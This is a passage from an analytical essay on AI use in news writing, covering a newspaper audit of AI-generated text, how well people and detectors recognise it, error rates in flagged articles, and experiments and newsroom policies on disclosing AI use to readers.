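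People who favour holding a named person responsible for errors have a good argument. A reporter who knows she could lose her job over a false quotation has a reason to check it against the source. A rule that blamed only the software would remove that reason, and nobody can discipline a language model. Naming a responsible person also gives anyone who is misquoted somebody to call, and it gives an editor grounds to refuse a draft she hasn't had time to check.

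The evidence on whether responsibility improves checking is less encouraging. Peer reviewers who had to sign their reports found no more planted weaknesses than those who didn't, and the raters in Google DeepMind's experiment were no more accurate overall when they could double their pay. Neither group was risking a career, so the incentive in a newsroom may well be stronger. But an incentive helps only if the person can do the check, and someone with nine minutes per article will still miss a lot of errors, even if they are afraid of missing one.

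People complain about false quotations but rarely about an edit that removes "may have". Blame after publication therefore encourages reviewers to look for errors that outsiders can find, but gives them little reason to look for those that only a comparison with the source would reveal.

Green proposes requiring an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and allowing the public to review the evidence. For a newsroom, the first requirement would mean testing its editors with planted errors. If the editors miss most of the errors, making them sign a form won't help, but giving them fewer drafts to review might.

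A newspaper could also replace the "reviewed" box on its approval form with space for the editor to list which sources she opened and what she left unchecked. For the road-markings story, she might write that she had compared the draft with the council's survey and confirmed Dr Rees's words by phone, but hadn't checked the collision figures. This would take her about a minute, and the night editor would know that those figures still needed checking.

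## How often is AI use disclosed, and what does disclosure do?

A note about unchecked figures helps the night editor, but readers rarely see any disclosure of AI use, even when a model wrote the whole story.

### An audit of 1,528 newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, looked for AI-generated text in 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. About twice a week, they downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each newspaper. They ran every article through Pangram, an AI-text detector that scores each segment of a text and labels the whole article human-written, AI-generated or mixed. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, about 9% in all.

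A mixed label means some passages read like a person's writing and others like a model's. It doesn't show whether a reporter had a model polish two paragraphs or rewrote two paragraphs of a model's draft.

AI use varied widely between newspapers. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, and 1.7% in larger ones. But half of the smaller newspapers had rates below 3%, so a minority of heavy users account for much of the gap. Weather stories had the highest rate of any subject, at 28%. The rate for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, was 31%.

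At The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces that summer but only 0.7% of news articles. Most writers with flagged opinion pieces were occasional contributors, and regular columnists wrote almost none of the flagged pieces. Guests also wrote both of the disputed columns of August 2026. AI rules that cover only a newspaper's staff therefore don't apply to the people most likely to send in AI text.

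To measure disclosure, the researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any statement that AI was used. Seven articles had one, and the other 193 (96.5%) did not. They also report that 94.0% of publishers disclosed nothing, but this figure refers to published policies, not labels on articles. Twelve of the 200 newspapers had a public policy allowing AI, two had a policy banning it, and 186 had no public policy. Pangram had flagged an article in each of the two newspapers with a ban.

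The share of all flagged articles with a disclosure may be higher than 3.5%, because taking one article per newspaper gives a small weekly the same weight as a website that publishes automated weather reports every day. Advance Publications, a large newspaper owner, discloses AI use in its weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81% of its weather coverage. Some of the mixed articles may not have needed a label, if a model had only corrected the grammar.

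The researchers separately followed ten reporters, chosen because each had at least three flagged articles. Pangram flagged almost nothing they had written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it flagged 40% of their articles from 2025. None of the ten disclosed any AI use to readers.

A reporter can also publish AI text without knowing it, and so can't disclose it, because people who send statements to newspapers use chatbots too. Pangram flagged at least one quotation as AI-generated in 3.4% of the articles that it labelled human-written and that contained a fairly long quotation. One of these quotations was a polished statement about shade and greenery on school campuses, which the reporter had probably received in writing. Pangram is less reliable on short passages, so some of these flags may be wrong.

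### Why flagged articles had more errors

Russell and colleagues also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5 of those labelled human-written. In an article about its own history, one newspaper said it printed five issues a week, but it prints two. Another quoted an official at a public meeting in words that don't appear in the transcript.

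The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because only five of the human-written articles contained an error. By a rough calculation, the true ratio could be from about 3 to 20.

But the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the errors. A newspaper with one overworked editor is more likely to use a model and less likely to check facts, so it might publish more errors than a well-staffed newspaper even without AI. Some subjects are also easier to get wrong than others. In describing the check, the researchers don't mention matching the two groups by newspaper or subject, or say whether the people checking knew which articles Pangram had flagged. Anyone who knew might have looked harder at those articles.

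Some of the errors may also have come from the sources. In one flagged article, a sentence beginning "We know that" gives the share of American women on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, as 52%, when it is 19%. The sentence reads like something a speaker said, and if so, a human reporter could easily have copied the error too.

AI probably caused many of the errors, because models invent quotations in controlled tests. To find out how many, a newsroom could give its reporters the same notes, choose at random who may use a model, and count the errors left after normal editing.

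The 41% is more useful as evidence about review, because nobody at the newspapers removed those errors before publication, whatever caused them. But it doesn't measure what share of errors reviewers catch, and we don't know whether anyone reviewed the drafts. The check also left out the mixed articles, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes when a reporter has a model edit her own copy.

### How well can people recognise AI text?

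All these figures depend on Pangram correctly identifying which articles contain AI text. Some of the audit's authors work for Pangram Labs, the company that makes the detector, so independent tests of it matter.

One of the audit's lead authors had already tested how well people detect AI-written text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge whether non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words were written by a human or by AI. Half the articles came from publications such as National Geographic and The New York Times, and a model wrote the other half from the same headlines.

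On the first 60 articles, four people who didn't use language models for writing recognised 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones. This was about as accurate as guessing, yet they were confident in their answers. Five people who often used models for writing work, and who hadn't been trained for the task, recognised 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

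These five went on to judge 300 articles in all. By majority vote, they missed one of the 150 AI articles and wrongly flagged none of the 150 human ones. They beat every automatic detector in the test except Pangram, whose best version also missed one AI article but wrongly flagged four human ones.

Individual results varied more. One of the five readers recognised only 5 of the 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro as AI-written, and none of another 30 that the model wrote when told to sound human. At $2 per reader for each article, a vote of five costs $10, which a newspaper might pay to settle a dispute over a column but not to screen a day's articles.

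The five relied heavily on vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", and on vaguely optimistic endings as signs of AI writing. They also noticed that people tend to repeat "says", while models more often use "notes" or "explains". These are habits of models from 2024, and newer models may have different ones. A writer who knows the list can also remove the words.

Knowing how language models work doesn't seem to be enough to recognise their writing. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 33 people with a background in machine learning read research abstracts and guessed whether each was written by a person, written by a model, or written by a person and edited by a model. They were right 35 times out of 98, or 36%, while random guessing would give 33%. They recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts that a model had written alone. The two experiments aren't directly comparable,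 because abstracts are short and formulaic, and edited text is harder to classify than text from a single author. Even so, editors shouldn't assume they can tell the difference unless they have tested themselves.

### How often detectors are wrong

A detector gives each text a score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. A higher threshold leads to fewer false accusations but more missed AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on matching passages from four AI models. The table gives the results for news, with the range across the four models in the last column.

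| Detector | Human-written news wrongly flagged | AI-written news missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.08% | 0% to 0.33% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.26% | 0% to 1.03% |
| GPTZero | 1.00% | 0% to 1.67% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 77.75% | 5.67% to 14.33% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors perform, because the researchers set each threshold where it worked best on the same texts they used for the test. The test also included only 300 human-written news articles, too few to precisely measure an error rate as low as Pangram's.

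The newspaper audit has a better check on false alarms. Of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, Pangram flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the audit's 186,507 articles. It flagged 17,059, or 9%, which is too many for false alarms of this kind to explain.

Detectors produce conflicting labels for published news more often than the laboratory results suggest. When the audit's researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated, it classified 108 as human-written. Editors may have changed some of these articles before publication, which would make them harder to classify than a model's unedited output.

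An editor who has to judge one contributor needs to know how many flags are false. Let *p* be the share of submissions that contain AI text, *d* the share of those that the detector flags, and *f* the share of human-written submissions that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{share of flags that are false} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + dp}.$$

Suppose 4.6% of opinion pieces contain AI text and the detector flags 98% of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other pieces, about one flag in six is false; if it wrongly flags 0.1%, about one in fifty is. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask a contributor for her notes, but with most detectors it's a poor reason to accuse her.

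### Recognising AI text doesn't find its errors

The five expert readers could judge whether AI wrote a text without opening a source, because a word like "crucial" is a clue to who wrote a sentence but not to whether it's true. Even a perfect detector would label Ben Black's prank as human-written, without showing that it was false.

In the audit, Pangram labelled about 52 of every 1,000 articles AI-generated and 908 human-written. If 41% of the first group and 5% of the second contain an error, that makes about 21 faulty AI articles and 45 faulty human-written ones. Leaving aside mixed articles, an editor who checked only flagged articles would miss about two thirds of the faulty ones. The 5% rests on five articles, so this proportion is rough, but human-written news is so much more common that it can easily contain most of the errors.

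An editor with time to check only a few articles could still reasonably start with the flagged ones, since each is more likely to contain an error.

### What labels do to readers

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested whether a label disclosing AI use warns readers to be careful or simply puts them off. The 40 participants came from around a research campus, and most were aged 25 to 34. Each read 12 short news articles over three sessions, half on politics and half on lifestyle. ChatGPT had worked on all the articles, making small changes to a published story for the low-AI versions and writing a new story from the published one for the high-AI versions.

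Everyone read the first four articles without disclosure. For the other eight, one group saw a single line at the top, for example that an AI tool had largely generated the article. The other group saw a paragraph listing what AI had done, with a note that human editors had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors. After each article, readers rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was. They could also spend a token to see its source. At the end of each session, they decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet.

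| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles only | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of articles whose source people looked up | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The one-line disclosure had no clear effect on trust or subscriptions. The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. Fewer people wanted to subscribe after reading it, though the difference was statistically significant only for the high-AI articles, where 22% would subscribe (four people, given the size of the group). The amount of AI involvement made little difference to the trust ratings.

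The detailed notice may have put readers off because it disclosed more AI use, not because it was longer. For the low-AI articles, it mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking, while the single-line notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing.

The rise in source-checking rests on a weak measure. Spending a token revealed only the original outlet's logo and headline, so nobody could compare a claim with its source. Readers most often said they spent tokens because the subject interested them, and eight spent one because they had reached the last article. Readers also believed their tokens were limited, so they may have saved them during the first session, which had no disclosures. The comparison between one-line and detailed notices doesn't have this problem, because both groups saw their notices in the same two sessions.

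The results in the table come from 34 people. The researchers excluded the other six for not noticing or not reading the disclosure in at least one session, even though it was at the top of the article and they had been instructed to read it. Ordinary readers, who get no such instructions, will probably miss disclosures more often.

The experiment didn't deliberately vary the accuracy of the articles, so it can't show whether readers who lost trust were right to do so. A useful label would reduce trust in faulty articles without reducing trust in sound ones, and the experiment couldn't test for that.

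### What readers' eyes did

The same team recorded readers' eye movements and obtained usable recordings from 30 people (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*). The design and sample details match the trust experiment so closely that these are almost certainly the same readers, so the results don't independently confirm that experiment's findings.

Readers who saw the one-line notice rested their eyes on the page for about 19% longer than those who saw the detailed notice. Their eyes also made more jumps, at 222 per article compared with 187. The differences were clearest for articles that AI had only edited. Pupil width, a sign of mental effort, hardly changed, and readers didn't report working harder.

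The researchers think readers who see a one-line notice learn that AI was involved but not how, so they search the article for signs of it. They think the detailed notice explains how AI was used, so readers read normally. This is plausible, and several readers did find the single line vague. But the measurements cover the notice and the article together, and readers given the detailed notice spent less time looking overall, even though they had more to read. They may have been reassured, or they may have lost interest in the article, which would fit their reluctance to subscribe.

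### What people say about AI in the news

Surveys mostly find that AI makes people trust news less. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that 56% of adults in Britain trust an AI-written story less than one written by a person. In Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, 42% of respondents said a disclosure made them less likely to trust a story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. People who already distrusted the news media were more likely to react badly to a disclosure.

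The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States. According to the Reuters Institute's summary, people prefer news led by humans and are more comfortable with AI behind the scenes, in tasks such as editing or translation. They expect greater use of AI to make news cheaper and faster but less transparent and less trustworthy. Behind-the-scenes editing is safe only if it preserves the meaning, and in experiments AI editing often changed it.

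People also want to know about AI use even when it makes them trust a story less. In the trust experiment, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the detailed notice, which was associated with the fewest subscriptions. Prajod and colleagues see this as a trade-off between trust and transparency. Another interpretation is that readers want the information so that they can act on it, for example by deciding not to subscribe.

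Disclosure doesn't always lower trust. In the experiment with research abstracts, one group of 36 people knew how much a model had contributed to each abstract, while another group had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, model-edited abstracts received an average trust rating of 0.83 from the people who knew and 0.28 from those who guessed. Human-written abstracts received 0.78 and 0.38, and the two groups' ratings of fully generated abstracts were almost equal. Akpinar and colleagues tested whether each rating differed from neutral, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two groups. Having to think about whether AI was involved may also have made the guessers suspicious of everything, though many newspaper readers are now in a similar position.

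### Why VG and Dagbladet dropped their labels

In January 2025, all four Norwegian newsrooms that Reisjå and Løvlie studied required staff to label content made with AI's help. By the autumn, the two tabloids, VG and Dagbladet, had loosened this requirement. VG had replaced its rule requiring clear labels on AI-generated content with one requiring "clear and understandable information" about how AI is part of the newspaper's journalism, which a single page can provide. Dagbladet had removed its labels altogether. During the election campaign, both newspapers put a link to general information about AI at the bottom of every article.

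Dagbladet's manager said that AI was now used in many parts of the writing process and that readers probably expect it. VG's manager said the newspaper doesn't tell readers when it uses Excel either. During the election, 60% of VG's journalists were using AI, and the target was 80%. If most articles carry the same label, it no longer helps readers tell them apart.

The comparison with Excel is less convincing, because AI can change "may have contributed" to "have cut", while a spreadsheet can contain a wrong formula but won't reword a claim. AI also did more in the election quizzes than readers might expect. VG published at least one question as the model had worded it, and Dagbladet's quiz maker used AI to help weight the parties on a scale. None of the four quizzes mentioned AI. Voters choosing between parties have much more reason to know about these uses than about help with spelling.

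Newsrooms also have a commercial reason to disclose less about their use of AI. NRK's manager had noticed that readers grew sceptical when they learned AI was involved, and wondered whether using it was worth the loss of trust. The two tabloids' managers didn't give this as their reason for dropping labels, but doing so avoids that scepticism.

### A label on every article, a general notice or nothing

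The first argument for labelling every article is that readers want to know whether AI generated the one they are reading. Russell and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 76% of Americans attached great importance to knowing this. A label also helps editors who republish the story or use it as a source decide what to check. TV2's quiz maker argued that, over time, readers lose confidence when they can't tell what is AI and what isn't. The experiment with abstracts gives her some support, since participants who had to guess who wrote the text gave lower trust ratings even to human-written abstracts.

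However, labels can also make people doubt true information. Altay and Gilardi, whose work Prajod and colleagues cite, found that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true and written by a person. Readers apparently assumed that AI had done all the work. A newspaper that discloses its use of AI can therefore be trusted less than one that uses AI just as much but doesn't disclose it.

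A general notice avoids that penalty and suits routine uses. Prajod and colleagues review research which found that audiences prefer a statement about the whole organisation to a label on each article when AI does only routine tasks. Fifteen of the readers in their own study suggested a compromise, a short label that people can click for more detail. A link to the same policy page under every story can't provide that detail, because the page doesn't describe the individual story. Few people open the references in a chatbot's answer, and there is no obvious reason to expect more of them to open a newspaper's policy.

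People who oppose any disclosure argue that the newspaper is responsible for every word, whatever tools its staff used. Dagbladet's quiz maker compared AI with using Google or the telephone. European law similarly treats text differently when an editor has reviewed it and accepted responsibility for it. But the argument depends on the quality of the review, which readers can't see. And if an error reveals AI use that the newspaper didn't disclose, it has to explain why it said nothing as well as how the error happened.

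The evidence doesn't favour one policy for every use. These experiments measured readers' trust, attention and interest in subscribing, but not whether a label helped them notice false statements. Until somebody tests that, it seems reasonable to label an article when a model wrote much of it or nobody checked it, and to disclose the use of AI for spelling and transcription in a general notice. Russell and colleagues similarly suggest that newspapers publish which uses they allow without disclosure, allow with disclosure, or forbid.

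A label's content may matter as much as its placement. In another experiment that Prajod and colleagues review, people trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, but the loss of trust was smaller when the articles listed their sources. A list of sources also gives readers something to check, unlike a bare statement that AI helped.
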